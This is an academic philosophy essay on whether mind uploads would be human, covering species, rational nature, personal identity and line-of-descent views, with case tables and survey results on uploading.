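Oderberg first argues that what makes something a member of a species is its form, which covers its appearance, structure and characteristic ways of functioning. He thinks genes interest us only because of what they do, and that descent is irrelevant. Physicists know roughly how the chemical elements arose after the Big Bang, but they classify gold by its structure and behaviour, and he sees no reason to treat living things differently. Hull used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that species are historical and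 elements are not. Oderberg thinks anyone who appeals to this contrast is assuming what they need to show.

Oderberg holds that the human form is that of a rational animal. John Locke thought that a parrot able to hold a rational conversation would be a person but not a man, whereas Oderberg says it would be a human being who looked like a parrot. The ability to think in abstract concepts brings language and makes possible moral life, humour, planning and wondering about death. In his view, a creature with these abilities and a body that feeds itself and senses its surroundings resembles us in the ways that matter most.

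Oderberg tests the claim on Glog, an imaginary alien with three heads full of liquid hydrogen, twelve tentacles and a body of clay, which sucks in helium through a glass tube. Glog speaks in microwave pulses, but we could presumably learn to talk to it with the right instruments, and Oderberg sees no obstacle in principle. He therefore counts Glog as human, and treats Glog and *Homo sapiens* as two varieties of one species, like Great Danes and Chihuahuas.

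On his view, enhancement can't produce a new species either, because greater intelligence or strength is only a difference of degree. A being of a higher kind than humans would have to lack a body, like an angel, or be God. He adds that a war between ordinary and enhanced people would therefore be a civil war.

In a footnote, Oderberg doubts that uploading is possible but grants it for the sake of argument. He says that an upload who really was a person would need some kind of body to interact with the world, organs of perception to supply her mind with material, and feelings and a will. A body that provided all this would have the basic features of any animal body, whatever it was made of. He sees no more reason to deny that she is "one of us" than to deny that Glog is.

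This conclusion is surprisingly generous, and he is not obviously entitled to it. Elsewhere in the paper he says that living things feed, metabolise, reproduce and keep themselves stable, and Glog does most of this in its own peculiar way. A robot with cameras and hands perceives and acts, but it doesn't grow or reproduce, and charging a battery barely counts as nutrition. If Oderberg holds to his definition of life, he should probably admit only uploads whose bodies maintain themselves much as organisms do.

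His argument also has an implication, which he doesn't draw, for an upload with no body. He holds that there is no kind of rational being between human beings and angels, who know things directly, without senses. A bodiless upload would not be an angel, because it depends on hardware and learned what it knows through Mara's eyes and ears. So if it can still think, Oderberg would have to classify it as a human being cut off from her senses, or admit a kind of rational being that his scheme has no room for. He might instead deny that it could think, but he would need a further argument, because a person floating in a dark, silent tank doesn't stop thinking at once.

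### Choosing among an upload's kinds

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon appeals to kinds without relying on a theory of substances. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that morality requires us to act in ways we could justify to others. We owe this justification at least to every being of a kind that is normally capable of responding to reasons. This includes a child who will never reason, because human beings normally do. On this view, an upload's kind matters mainly when the upload itself can't reason.

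An upload belongs to several kinds at once, since it is a program, an emulation and, arguably, a human mind. Human minds normally respond to reasons, but most programs, such as payroll systems, don't. Emulations have no track record, and early ones would probably fail in large numbers. Philosophers call this a reference-class problem. Whether an upload's kind normally responds to reasons depends on which kind one chooses, so a kind-based account needs some reason for choosing one.

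Reading "normally" as "usually" gives absurd results. Suppose a company tests a scanner by making a million emulations that can't respond to reasons. Emulations would then no longer normally respond to reasons, and an impaired upload would lose its status because of a test it had nothing to do with.

So "normally" should mean what happens when things go as they should for a thing of that kind. The standard for an animal is healthy development, while the standard for an artefact usually comes from its purpose. An emulation's purpose is to reproduce a particular human mind, which is why an emulation that can't recognise faces is faulty and a spreadsheet that can't is fine. This is a fairly good reason to compare uploads with human minds, but letting purpose set the standard gives the makers too much power. If a company deliberately built a simplified, docile version of Mara that could not weigh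 reasons, the product would meet the intended standard, and the company would have lowered her status simply by intending to make her that way. Parents who hoped for a child like that could not change what kind of being the child was.

It is better to classify an individual by the kind that explains the most about it. Being a program explains why the upload can be paused, but being a human mind explains more, including what it fears, how it argues with Mara's daughter and what it finds funny. Oderberg's preference for classifying by structure and function supports the same classification, regardless of what the makers wanted. But Lee and George could not accept "human mind" as the answer, because on their view a mind is something that a human being has, and status belongs to the human being.

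The table shows what the accounts imply for Mara's successors. The philosophers have not drawn these implications themselves, except in Oderberg's remarks on uploads.

| Successor | Lee and George | Liao | Scanlon | Oderberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Neurons replaced one by one | Full status if the electronics are part of her | Has rights | Full status | Human |
| (b) Destructive scan, and the copy in (c) | Full status only if it is a substance that chooses freely | Probably has rights, perhaps not human rights | Full status, by its own abilities | Human, if it is a person with a suitable body |
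| (d) Incomplete scan | As for (b) | Has rights if enough of the structure works together | Depends on the choice of kind if it can't reason | As for (b) |
| (e) Model trained on her letters | Probably none, as an artefact | Depends on the model's own structure | Depends on whether the model itself, or its kind, responds to reasons | Not human without a person and a suitable body |

Case (e) is especially awkward for Scanlon. A modern language model can follow an argument and change its answer, and someone might call that responding to reasons. But the ability would come mostly from the large body of text its developers trained it on. Mara's letters would have given it her manner, so any standing that came from its reasoning would be the same if someone else had written the letters.

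### Whether a mind needs a living body

Some philosophers in the same tradition think a scan could never produce a mind. Fuchs (2019), in *In Defense of the Human Person*, calls uploading "impossible in principle". He argues that a scan copies only information, which means nothing without a subject to understand it. Being a subject is not a further piece of information, so a scan can't copy it. He also argues that the brain doesn't produce consciousness alone, because the background feeling of being alive comes from constant regulation between the brain and the rest of the body, and perception comes from a body moving about in its surroundings.

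The philosopher Georg Gasser presents a more explicitly Aristotelian version in De Gruyter's *Can We Cheat Death via Mind-Uploading?*. He holds that mental life expresses the nature of a particular kind of organism. He thinks readers of Kafka accept too quickly that the insect in the bed is still Gregor Samsa, because an insect's body would let Gregor perceive and do different things, and so would give him a different grasp of the world. Gasser also notes that every conscious system we know of is alive. This is weak evidence that consciousness requires life, since everything that could play chess was also alive until the twentieth century.

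The opposing view, functionalism, holds that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince and want it to stop. If so, anything with the same causal organisation as Mara's brain would have her mental states, whatever it was made of. David Chalmers supports a related claim about consciousness with a case much like (a). Suppose Mara's experience faded as the surgeons worked. Halfway through, she would see only a dull pink but sincerely insist that she saw bright red, even though her reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person could be so mistaken about her own experience.

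An embodiment theorist can accept this argument, because Mara keeps a living body throughout case (a). To reach case (b), the surgeons would have to replace the rest of her. A functionalist will say that this makes no difference and that engineers can emulate the body too, including its hormones and heartbeat, and give it surroundings to move in. Fuchs insists that no algorithm could simulate these interactions, but he gives little argument for this. His first argument is weaker still, because a running computer is as much a physical process as a brain is, and nobody has found a subject in a brain either.

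The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like chess, which a computer can really play, or more like digestion, which it can only simulate. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed, show that a mind can continue with hardly any movement. But their bodies still breathe, pump blood and send signals to the brain, so these cases don't show whether a mind could exist without those processes.

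The two sides also need to say what degree of embodiment they mean. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, uses four grades from the philosopher Ron Chrisley. A system may merely run on some physical material, form a single coherent physical structure, resemble an organism in some respects, or be alive. An upload spread over several data centres meets only the first standard, but in a humanoid robot it would meet the third. Fuchs requires the fourth, and Oderberg, in a footnote, seems to require something between the third and the fourth.

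A weaker form of Gasser's argument applies even if emulations can be conscious. Perhaps an upload would have a mind, but its new body, or lack of one, would make that mind too different from ours to be human. The same reasoning would seem to exclude some humans, however. A woman born deaf and blind, or without limbs, also perceives and does different things from most people, and nobody thinks she belongs to another kind.

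### Impaired human or healthy member of another kind

If Mara's upload runs on a server with no body, real or simulated, and communicates only by text, it can't walk, smell, eat or touch anyone. It might be a severely impaired human being, or a healthy member of a kind that doesn't do such things. On Aristotle's account, a man who can't see is blind because sight belongs to his nature, but a stone that can't see isn't impaired.

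At first the upload would be very like a patient with locked-in syndrome. It would have an old woman's memory of a working body, and it might be hungry or want to hold its daughter's hand. By contrast, Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, which McKeown discusses, never had a body. By the end of the film she is talking to thousands of other systems at once and is in love with hundreds of people, and it would be a misunderstanding to describe her as a disabled woman. McKeown argues that what a being can do shapes what it values. If so, an upload that started out like the patient might become more like Samantha over the years, with no clear point at which it changed.

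Engineers could also speed up the change by deleting the upload's hunger. If the upload is an impaired human being, that would be like treating a blind man by removing his wish to see. If it belongs to another kind, they would only be removing something left over from Mara's life. Oderberg's comparison with dogs suggests that the upload might instead be a healthy example of an unusual variety of human being, just as a Chihuahua is not a stunted Great Dane. But Oderberg would first have to accept that something without a body can be an animal.

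If the upload is a rational substance, Lee and George would give it full status whether it is an impaired human being or a healthy member of another kind. The difference matters more for what other people owe it. An impaired human being has a claim to treatment, so the company that made the upload might have to give it eyes, ears and some sort of body. Merely lacking these would not give a healthy member of another kind the same claim, although it could still ask for them.

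## The view that a person carries human status into the computer

On the species view and the rational-nature view, an upload's membership depends on what sort of thing it is. One can also start from who it is. If Mara herself wakes up in the computer, then a woman who has belonged to humanity for seventy years is in there, and it would be odd if a scan had ended her membership. The argument goes as follows:

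1. Mara is a member of humanity.
2. The upload is Mara.
3. Nobody stops being a member of humanity by changing bodies.
4. So the upload is a member of humanity.

Philosophers have written a great deal about whether the upload is Mara (the identity premise) and much less about whether membership in humanity survives a change of body (the status premise). The argument needs both premises, because people lose many properties while remaining the same individual. Mara, for example, is no longer a schoolgirl or four feet tall.

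The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't need a definition of humanity. Whatever made Mara a member, she remains one after she is uploaded. The argument also gives her upload a claim to membership that an intelligent alien lacks, even if their abilities are similar.

### Psychological continuity

The usual support for the identity premise goes back to John Locke, who defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. Locke thought a later person is the same as an earlier one if the later one's consciousness, mainly as memory, reaches back to the earlier one. Thomas Reid pointed out a difficulty in 1785. An old general may remember being a young officer, and the officer may have remembered being a schoolboy, although the general has forgotten being the schoolboy. By Locke's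 test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy.

Later philosophers avoid this by requiring only psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character in which earlier mental states cause later ones. The officer then links the general to the boy. In case (b), the upload seems continuous with Mara in this way. Her memory of her wedding caused the upload's memory of it, through the scan.

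The best-known test case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A scanner on Earth destroys Parfit's body while recording the state of every cell. It radios the information to Mars, where a machine builds an exact copy from new matter. The man on Mars remembers pressing the button that started the scan, so people who think identity consists in psychological continuity will tend to say that Parfit has travelled to Mars. Parfit himself concluded that psychological connection, rather than identity as such, is what matters in survival.

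In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) extends this reasoning to uploads. He argues that if an upload of Mara is Mara, its causal connection to her must be part of the reason, because resemblance is not enough. A twin who matched Mara molecule for molecule would have the same kind of experiences, but anyone who killed Mara and spared the twin would still have killed Mara. Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive a destructive scan, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to have one.

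### Walker's version

Walker (2011) is more confident in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. He assumes that computers can think and that a scan can capture everything relevant. He argues that if a person can survive a move from one human body to another, they can also survive a move to a silicon body. He uses several stories to argue against opponents who hold that nobody outlives their body.

In one of Walker's thought experiments, you are going to have a massive stroke within twelve hours and lose much of your memory and intelligence. Aliens can't prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, provided that only one of the two bodies survives. Most people Walker asked said they would let the replica live. To rule out unselfish motives, he stipulates that you care only about yourself and would rather live with the damage than die. But he doesn't report asking people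 again with those stipulations, and someone who doubted that she would survive as the replica might well change her answer.

In another story, aliens have been replacing everyone's body each night to save us from deadly radiation. Walker thinks people who discovered this would go on treating their children and driving licences as their own, and would not conclude that they had been born that morning. He is probably right about how they would behave, but they would have strong practical reasons to carry on as before even if they thought they were only a day old.

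Walker also argues from the needs of society. If the law held that nobody survives replication, a man could murder someone and then step into the replicator, and the replica would be legally innocent. That would be a good reason for courts to punish the replica, but it doesn't prove that the replica is the murderer. Courts can already hold a company liable for the debts of a business it has absorbed without treating the two as having always been the same company.

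Walker ultimately defends a qualified form of the identity premise. He relies on Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. A page may contain twenty tokens of the word "the", but English has only one such word. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play still exists. Walker thinks that a destructive scan similarly destroys the token of a person but preserves the type.

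This is too weak for the argument about human status, because the members of humanity are individual people (tokens), not types of people. By Walker's own account, the individual who belonged to humanity for seventy years is dead, and a new individual of the same type has replaced her. Her type still exists, but nobody can owe anything to a type, any more than to the play *Hamlet*. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) objects that comparisons with books leave out the reader. Two people reading the same novel at the same pace, and thinking of nothing else, may for a while have exactly similar minds, but they are still two readers.

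### Olson's case against the identity premise

Transhumanists hope to use technology to free people from ageing, death and the other limits of being human. Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, examines their assumption that technology could move a person from a human organism to a computer. He thinks that it presupposes three claims:

- A computer could have, or at least house, a mind like ours, including self-consciousness.
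- You and I could become computer people of that kind.
- Engineers could one day bring this about.

Olson grants for the sake of argument that computer people are possible, though he sees no reason to be hopeful about the engineering. He disputes the claim that *we* could become computer people, which doesn't follow from their being possible. He points out that there might be gods even if none of us could become one. Similarly, even if there is a next world full of people like us, believers in resurrection still have to explain how someone whose body has rotted in the grave could get there.

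Olson concludes that anyone who thinks people can move into computers must also deny that a computer itself could ever think, and can say at most that a thinking being could inhabit one. He finds the alternative absurd. If Mara moved into the computer and loading the program also made the machine itself conscious, there would be two conscious beings, one that used to be Mara and one that used to be an unthinking machine. Both would seem to remember her life, and neither could tell which one it was.

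One of his objections is that engineers could load the same scan onto two computers, and one woman can't be two people. Another, which he calls the duplication problem, arises even with a single copy. Imagine that the British and Austrian Wittgenstein Societies each obtain a scan of Wittgenstein's brain made shortly before his death in 1951. The British want only a replica that can answer their long list of questions about his work, because they think Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrians want the man himself, to attract foreign visitors.

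The Austrians want to revive Wittgenstein and the British want only a replica of him, but both would load the same information onto the same sort of machine. If that is enough to bring Wittgenstein back, the British can't avoid bringing him back, and creating a replica of a man is the same as reviving him. But an original is surely different from a copy, since a perfect replica of the Rosetta Stone made today would not be the Rosetta Stone.

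A defender of psychological continuity can reply that the British are asking for something impossible. On this view, a copy that gets its memories from Wittgenstein's own is Wittgenstein. A mere replica would match him by coincidence, with no causal connection to his mind. The Rosetta Stone is different because it has no psychology that could continue in another stone. Olson doesn't think the duplication problem is very deep, since it applies equally to *Star Trek* teleportation, which involves no computer people.

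He thinks the real problem is that people are material things. A material thing can exchange all its matter gradually, as a living body more or less does, but not all at once. As in his brick example, the usual kind of uploading moves no matter, so it can't move the person.

Olson supports this with his view that each of us is an animal, which philosophers call animalism. When Mara looks in a mirror, she sees an animal that has her size, weight and temperature and does whatever she does. If she were something else, it would be hard to explain why the animal, which has a working brain, doesn't also think her thoughts. The animal was also once a microscopic embryo, which no computer ever was. Olson adds that even if we were brains, a scan would leave us behind.

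A well-known difficulty for animalism is that Mara would seem to go on existing if surgeons removed everything except her brain and kept it working, although a brain on its own doesn't look like an animal. Weber mentions in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that some animalists reply that the organism survives for as long as its brain does. But in case (b) the scanner destroys the brain too, so neither the difficulty nor the reply is a reason to think that Mara continues in the computer.

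### Patterns, statues and temporal parts

One way to answer Olson is to deny that people are material things. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists while the water changes. A person's pattern could presumably occur first in a brain and then in a computer. The duplication problem would disappear, since both societies would have the original Wittgenstein, just as two copies of *Moby-Dick* contain the same novel.

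Olson thinks this is impossible to take seriously. Mara's body has many patterns, including the arrangement of her limbs and the flow of food through her gut, and it is unclear what could make exactly one of them conscious. Patterns also don't change. If people move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs stop having one pattern and start having another. But Mara wakes up and falls asleep, so she does change.

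A better comparison for the defender is a chess match. Two players might start a match on a wooden board, lose the board in a fire and finish on another from their notes. The match is a particular event, not an abstract pattern. It changes with every move, and it continues even though no matter passes from one board to the other. If Mara is a mental life, she might continue in a computer in the same way, and Olson's point about change would not count against her. However, chess is played by the players, not by the match. A mental life likewise seems to be something a thinker has, and Olson can still ask what the thinker is.

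One can also accept that people are material but deny that they need material continuity. Baker, in *Material Persons and the Doctrine of Resurrection*, holds that our bodies constitute us but are not identical to us. The usual comparison is with a statue and its clay. If a sculptor replaces the statue's arm, the same statue is then made of a different lump. Perhaps an animal could constitute Mara now and part of a computer could constitute her later. Olson objects that this merely asserts that people don't need material continuity, without explaining how something made entirely of matter could travel by telegraph.

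That is a fair complaint, but Olson bases his requirement on things like stones, shoes and dogs, and the dispute is over whether people are like them in this respect. In a footnote, he suggests a deeper reason, which is that a lasting thing has to cause its own continued existence. It may need food or medicine, but outside help can't be the only cause. Mara's brain affects what the upload is like, but the scanner and the engineers bring the upload into existence.

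People who accept psychological continuity disagree about how earlier mental states must cause later ones. On the wide view, any causal route will do, including a scan, while on the narrow view the route has to run through the same continuing brain. Weber thinks that if any account of personal identity is standard, it is the narrow one. So a philosopher can believe that Mara's identity is psychological and still deny that she survives case (b).

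Olson thinks that the best defence of uploading relies on temporal parts. On this view, things extend through time much as they extend through space, so Mara's childhood is a part of her, as her foot is. If we also assume that any things, however scattered, make up a further thing, then there is an object that consists of Mara until the scan and the upload afterwards. This object is material and it thinks, and it gets from a body to a computer without any matter having to move.

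But there are many objects like this. Another consists of Mara until midnight and her neighbour from then on, and nobody would call that a person. Olson suggests that two stages belong to the same person only if the earlier has a selfish reason to care about the later. He then imagines criminals who scan him without harming him and let him choose whether they torture him or the resulting computer person. Even if he were completely selfish, he would much rather they tortured the computer person. He infers that uploading doesn't preserve what matters in survival, and so that the object consisting of him before the scan and the computer person afterwards is not a person. He admits that he is not very confident about this.

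A defender can object that the original still exists in this example. Mara might care more about her own body than about the upload in case (c), and still care selfishly about the upload in case (b), where nothing else of her will be left. Olson replies that he knows of no philosopher who has made selfish concern depend on who else exists. But some philosophers already think that identity depends on who else exists. Chalmers describes closest-continuer theories, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. A defender could easily extend this view to selfish concern.

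Temporal parts create another problem for the argument about human status. If the Austrians run their scan, the computer will contain the latest stage of two objects, one that began in 1889 and one that has just begun. Olson explains that, on this view, whether they have revived Wittgenstein or made a replica depends only on which object we choose to call a person. Whether deleting the upload killed a human being would then also depend on how we use a word.

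Transhumanists could give up the claim of identity and say that uploading is just as good as survival, a possibility that Olson (2022) also considers in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*. That might be enough for someone deciding whether to upload, but it doesn't help the argument about human status, which requires the upload to *be* Mara.

### Gradual replacement

In case (a), the surgeons replace Mara's neurons one at a time, and she could be awake throughout. Chalmers imagines engineers replacing 1% of a man's brain every month for 100 months. If he is the same man after each month as he was before it, then he is the same man at the end as at the beginning. Anyone who denies that he survives has to say either that replacing some small piece, perhaps a single neuron, killed him, or that survival comes in degrees. Chalmers finds both hard to accept, partly because ordinary brain changes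 might then be killing us too. He also thinks that a single unbroken stream of consciousness is extremely strong evidence of a single person. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

He then imagines speeding up the process from months to hours to seconds. If people survive at every speed, they should presumably survive when the engineers replace the whole brain at once, so an argument that starts from a very cautious procedure may support a much more drastic one.

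Olson describes a gradual procedure in which a computer takes over the brain's work piece by piece, communicating with the remaining neurons by radio. He concedes that the duplication problem doesn't seem to arise here. But he doubts that anyone believes in gradual uploading without also believing in the all-at-once kind, because he finds it hard to see what could explain the difference. Yet his own claim that a material thing can replace its matter gradually but not suddenly suggests an explanation.

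Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, also deny that there is a difference between gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, although they think that people survive both. They connect the two through a third procedure, instant replacement, in which artificial neurons take over from all the living ones at once. They stipulate that all three procedures produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom.

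Wiley and Koene reject the idea that a scan is worse than an instant replacement because the new brain is somewhere else. Instant replacement also shifts each neuron's function, by perhaps 10 to 100 microns, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the living neuron next to it. Over billions of neurons, these shifts add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. If a shift of a few microns is safe and one of a few metres is fatal, either there is a precise distance at which people start to die, or a shift in between produces someone who is partly Mara and partly somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas indefensible.

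Wiley and Koene argue the same way about speed. Replacing a brain over 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means replacing a million a second. No particular speed seems to be the point at which the person would fail to survive. They therefore prefer the simpler theory that neither speed nor distance matters. They also suspect that people trust the shorter distances only because humans can't notice them.

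Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A tree that sheds its leaves and grows new ones is the same tree, and a car with a new exhaust is the same car. If mechanics threw away every part and built the same model from new ones overnight, the owner would have a different car. The procedures can end in identical brains without being equivalent, because identity also depends on causal history. A perfect duplicate of Mara with no causal connection to her would not be Mara.

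Speed matters, on Weber's account, because of immanent causation, in which a thing's later states result from its own earlier ones. A replacement part starts out as an outsider. Once it has worked alongside the older parts for a while, it becomes one of them and helps to keep the thing going. He illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If someone replaces *r* parts in each unit of time, then once the process is under way, 3*r* parts are new at any moment. The share of old parts, which Weber uses to measure immanent causation, is

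(100 − 3*r*) / 100.

This share is 97% if someone replaces one part per unit of time, 85% if they replace five, and 70% if they replace ten. It is zero if they replace all 100 at once.

Gradual replacement slowly turns one brain from living tissue into silicon, while a scan or an instant replacement destroys one brain and starts another. If Mara survives only as long as the same brain continues to exist, she survives case (a) but not case (b). Weber calls this position "selective optimism". He accepts that at some speeds of replacement there may be no fact about whether she survives, but he thinks the same is true of trees and cars.

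Weber's reply to Wiley and Koene is convincing for ordinary objects. For brains, a lot depends on how a new part becomes an established one, and Weber says little about this except that the part must contribute actively to the brain's work. If a few milliseconds of signalling are enough, the surgeons could work extremely fast. If a part must also take part in growth and metabolism, as Olson thinks any part of an animal must, silicon neurons will never qualify, though they could on Liao's more permissive view of organisms. The radio version is harder still to defend, because it is doubtful that a machine across the room could become part of Mara's brain.

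Weber adds that even the standard biological view can favour gradual replacement, because it leaves the rest of the organism alive. But on Olson's version, the living body survives, not the electronics, so gradual replacement doesn't get anyone into a computer. The table shows what each view implies.

| What Mara is | (a) Neurons replaced one by one | (b) Destructive scan |
|---|---|---|
| An animal with only living parts (Olson) | Survives as a living body, without the electronics | Dies |
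| An animal that can have inorganic parts (Liao) | Can survive | Dies, since the animal stays behind |
| A person who needs the same continuing brain (Weber) | Survives | Dies |
| A mind that different hardware can run (Wiley and Koene) | Survives | Survives |

### What practitioners and philosophers think

For people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of human beings in the hope of reviving them, the identity premise is a practical matter. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, and 22 of the 46 they invited completed the questionnaire between April and June 2025. Respondents gave their view of whole-brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming a full emulation done as well as possible. Those who would never want biostasis themselves were asked to imagine how someone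 they knew who had signed up for it would answer.

| Would emulation be revival and allow continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards thinking that it would | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean towards thinking that it would not | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 (18%) |

The sample is small and unrepresentative. McKenzie and colleagues recruited respondents through their own professional networks and among the speakers at a biostasis conference. They acknowledge that people who choose this field are likely to be optimistic about it, and that some depend on it for a living. The wording also combines "mostly" with "fully", and revival with continuity of experience. McKenzie and colleagues cite an earlier survey of cryonicists, people who favour preservation by freezing, in which only about half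 felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic might be distressed to learn that it was an emulation. So asking the uploads would not settle whether anyone had survived.

Philosophers are much more pessimistic. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 27% of the 1,016 who answered the question on uploading accepted or leaned towards survival, and 54% towards death. For a teletransporter that used new matter, 35% favoured survival and 40% death. Yet 44% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and only 19% a biological one. This probably means that many philosophers who think identity is psychological don't expect to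 survive uploading. Some may think survival requires the same brain to continue, and others may doubt that an emulation would be conscious.

### Whether human status survives a change of body

None of these questions was about whether an upload would be human. Even if the upload is Mara, it is human only if the status premise is also true. Medicine gives that premise some support, since people with artificial hearts, missing limbs or total paralysis are as human as anyone else. Fairy tales support it too. If a witch turns a prince into a frog, anyone who knowingly kills the frog seems to have murdered the prince. But the patients still have human bodies, and the prince can still think and fear death, which could explain why killing him is wrong even if he is no longer human.

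Locke, whose work the psychological view comes from, would probably have rejected the status premise. He distinguished the same person from the same man, and took a man to be a living animal of a certain form. He thought that if a prince's consciousness entered a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince but not the same man. He could therefore have agreed that Mara was in the computer but denied that any human being was. Olson similarly says that a computer person may be human psychologically but not biologically. Many transhumanists would be glad of that, since they want to survive uploading in order to leave their humanity behind.

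Being human might be a stage that people can leave while remaining themselves, like being a teenager, or it might be permanent, like having been born in Lisbon. If humanity is a biological species and Mara can leave her organism, then being human is a stage. If she is human by nature, she can't stop being human without ceasing to exist, and the status premise is true. But philosophers who hold this second view, such as Lee and George, usually think a person is by nature a rational *animal*, which makes it much harder to believe that the upload is Mara. So it is difficult to find one account of Mara that makes both premises plausible.

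*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* identifies a similar tension in the wish to become posthuman. The wish makes sense only if identity is a deep fact beyond a person's psychology and body, but the argument that it can be fulfilled assumes that identity consists only of psychological or physical patterns. Human status raises the same difficulty. If being Mara just means having the right mental states with the right causes, it is unclear why being Mara should bring a status that those states would not bring by themselves.

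The best version of the status premise makes membership of humanity depend on a person's history, so anyone who began life as a human being remains one for as long as she exists, whatever happens to her body. The frog prince would still be human, much as a daughter remains part of her family however much she changes. But this view doesn't explain why a being's origin should matter so much. Suppose engineers design a digital mind from scratch that is as intelligent, kind and afraid of deletion as Mara's upload. The upload would be human and the designed mind would not, but that seems a poor reason to protect one more strongly than the other. Walker condemns "substratism", the idea that beings made of one material are inherently superior to those made of another, but rejecting that prejudice would help both minds equally.

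An upload would most need human status if it lost the ability to reason, because a lucid upload might have full moral status through its own abilities. Suppose a fault destroys the upload's memories and character and leaves it unable to reason. If it is still Mara, the status premise gives it the same standing as a woman with advanced dementia. But on the psychological view it is probably no longer Mara, because the chain of memories and character has broken. So the view that allows Mara to enter the computer also implies that she is probably gone when she would most need human status. Animalists can easily say that Mara would still be Mara if she had advanced dementia, but most deny that a scan could put her in a computer.

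Even if both premises are true, the argument covers only people who once had human bodies. Suppose Mara's upload and another upload design a new mind together and raise it as their child. The child has never been a human organism, so it has no earlier membership to carry over. If it is human, that must be because of the people it came from.

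## The view that humanity is a line of descent that can leave biology

The uploads' child might still be human if humanity is a line of descent that began with *Homo sapiens* but need not end with it. On this view, a later being is human if it comes from earlier members by a process that passes on membership, such as reproduction. If scanning also passes on membership, uploads are human, and there could still be human beings after the last human organism has died.

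The species view also relies on descent, but it requires the descendant to be a living animal. The argument that Mara carries her human status into the computer requires the upload to be Mara. The descent view requires neither, so the copy in case (c) could be human even though Mara is still alive and the copy is somebody else, just as her daughter is human without being Mara.

An unbroken line of descent doesn't settle whether something is still what it was at the start, as the history of languages shows. Few people today can read *Beowulf* without training, but scholars still call its language Old English because each generation learned the language from the one before. Latin also passed from parents to children without a break, yet Italians don't say that they speak Latin. A defender of the descent view therefore has to say which changes humanity could survive.

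### Definitions from the study of extinction

Most explicit definitions of this kind come from people who study the risk of human extinction and need to say what would have to die out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He used the same phrase to define humanity in a 2013 article, which Finneron-Burns quotes in *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means in debates about extinction. He reasoned that the biological concept of a species may not match what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, he thought, this need not be a catastrophe and might even, depending on what they became, be very desirable.

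The philosopher Toby Ord gave a narrower definition in *The Precipice* (2020). He wrote about humanity because human beings are the only creatures that we know of that respond to moral reasons. But he added that if we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them.

Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants, even non-biological ones, with at least comparable moral status. In a later paper, excerpted by Grilo (2024) in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves takes "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent *sentient* life. She wants to avoid making a fetish of species boundaries, but her definition requires the capacity to feel, and Bostrom's does not.

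| Definition | Where a member comes from | What a member is like |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Earth | Intelligent |
| Ord | *Homo sapiens*, or something we give rise to | A moral agent, if it is a new kind of being |
| Greaves and MacAskill | *Homo sapiens* or its descendants | Comparable in moral status, if it is a descendant |
| Greaves | Earth | Intelligent and sentient |

A lucid, conscious upload of Mara would probably be human on all four definitions. However, these philosophers want to know which futures would be terrible to lose, so it makes sense for their definitions to include any being that could make the future go well. They don't claim to have settled who has human rights. Greaves allows in a footnote that an AI without feelings could replace us without catastrophe if it went on to create many other beings with good lives, because her concern there is how well future lives go,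 whoever lives them.

### Mind children

The idea that machines could be our children is older than these definitions. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that thinking machines would replace biological humans. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, quotes him as cheerfully predicting that humanity had at most a hundred years left. Moravec called the machines our "artificial progeny" but also wrote that they would usurp the human race, so he saw them as our descendants but not as part of the human race. These views are consistent, since we are descended from fish and don't count ourselves as fish.

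The economist Robin Hanson later described a society of emulations, which he also regards as our descendants. Emulations have a better claim to be human than robots that engineers design from scratch, because each one starts as a copy of a human mind.

### Three kinds of extinction

Whether replacement by uploads would be human extinction depends on the meaning of "extinction" as well as "human". Torres thinks there are at least six kinds of human extinction and describes three of them in the 2023 article. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. In final extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, we have successors, but they lack something successors ought to have, such as consciousness.

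| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone, and nothing succeeds us | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone uploads, and the uploads are conscious | Yes | No | Only if the uploads lack something else they ought to have |
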